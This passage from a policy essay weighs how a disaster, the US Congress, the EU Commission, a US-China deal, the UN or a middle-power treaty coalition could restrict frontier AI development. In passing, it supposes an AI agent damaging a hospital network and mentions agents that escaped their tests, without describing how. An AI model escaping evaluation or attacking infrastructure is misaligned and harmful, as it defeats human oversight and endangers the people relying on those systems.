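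An AI disaster could also be hard to interpret. If an agent damaged a hospital network, officials might spend months arguing over whether it had acted on its own, followed a criminal's instructions or exposed poor security at the hospital. Each answer suggests a different law. A government that had suffered an AI attack might decide that it needed stronger models for defence and become less willing to accept a limit. For people who fear extinction, waiting for a disaster is also dangerous because humanity might not recover from the one that persuades everyone.

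A shock therefore seems most likely to speed up rules that officials have already drafted and that powerful governments can tolerate. It could plausibly bring reporting duties and mandatory testing within months. A long ban on superintelligence would require governments to sacrifice much more, and no shock in these cases led them to give up that much so quickly.

### Congress, Brussels and the great powers

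The forums where governments could set rules differ in who can block a rule and how soon it would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The last column is a judgement based on each forum's procedures.

| Forum | Who can block | How soon a rule could bind the leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Either chamber, 41 senators, or the president unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto | Months to two years after a bill passes |
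| European Commission | No single member state, though EU courts can overturn its decisions | **Already**, for models on the European market |
| United States and China | Either government | On signature, if existing national laws are strong enough to enforce it |
| UN General Assembly | No single state | Not directly, because its resolutions do not bind states |
| UN Security Council | Any of five permanent members, including the United States and China | Soon after a vote, through national laws |

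Congress has the most direct power over the leading companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

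The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to limiting development itself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Bills lapse when a new Congress takes office, so sponsors will have to start again in January. Most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would not apply until about September 2028.

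The president's opposition is a serious obstacle, but it could change. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Pentagon also dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers, though its officers did not much want the weapon.

The European Union already has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

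These powers are better suited to regulating sales than research. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. A developer could also train a model in the United States, use it there to build the next one, and never offer it to a European customer. The Commission could discourage this by keeping the developer's other products under close scrutiny, but it could not inspect an American data centre without American consent.

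An agreement between the United States and China would cover the countries where nearly all the leading developers are based. Only two governments would have to agree, but either could refuse. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited the development of AI models. The Cold War missile agreements show that two rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology, but those governments could check compliance by counting each other's missiles from space.

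The United Nations includes nearly every country but has little power to compel the two that matter most. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel assesses evidence and doesn't prescribe policy, but it could help governments agree on the danger, as the ozone treaty's expert panels did. The CCW's talks on autonomous weapons cover only one military use, and any party can block an agreement.

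The Security Council can bind every state. In April 2004 it unanimously required all of them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The five permanent members agreed because they wanted to restrain others, but limits on frontier AI would restrain two of the five.

### Could other countries go ahead alone?

Canada and Norway started treaties without the largest military powers, and a group of middle-sized countries could try the same with AI. The British prime minister has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. With majority voting and a deadline, the group could probably finish a treaty text in a year or two.

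The treaty would do much less than the agreements it is modelled on. Every country that gave up landmines removed a danger from places where its own army might fight, but most members of an AI coalition would have no frontier developer to restrain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from an incomplete list of large AI clusters, that the United States had about three-quarters of their computing power and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until its members accounted for two-thirds of world CFC consumption.

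Stigma would be a weak substitute for membership. It restrained the United States on landmines for years, partly because American officers had other weapons. It would have less effect on AI companies, which would be condemned for selling products that millions of the coalition's own citizens use every day.

Trade gives outsiders more leverage, since the chip supply depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, a major maker of memory chips. If these countries refused to sell to developers that broke the treaty, frontier training would slow within a few years as existing chips aged. They would lose some of their most valuable exports, though, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. The chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML also contain American parts, so Washington has a say in where they go. Unlike the ozone treaty's trade limits, this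 threat might not be credible, because carrying it out would badly hurt the countries making it.

A coalition would be weaker without the United States than without China, because its rules would not bind the three leading developers. A coalition with the United States but without China would bind them and could use the chip supply to hold back the rest, at least for a time.

A coalition without either power could still promise not to host developers who move to avoid limits elsewhere, and could prepare definitions and inspection rules for use after a shock. The Toronto Group did similar work on CFCs before scientists reported the ozone hole, but it included the United States, home of the world's largest CFC producer.
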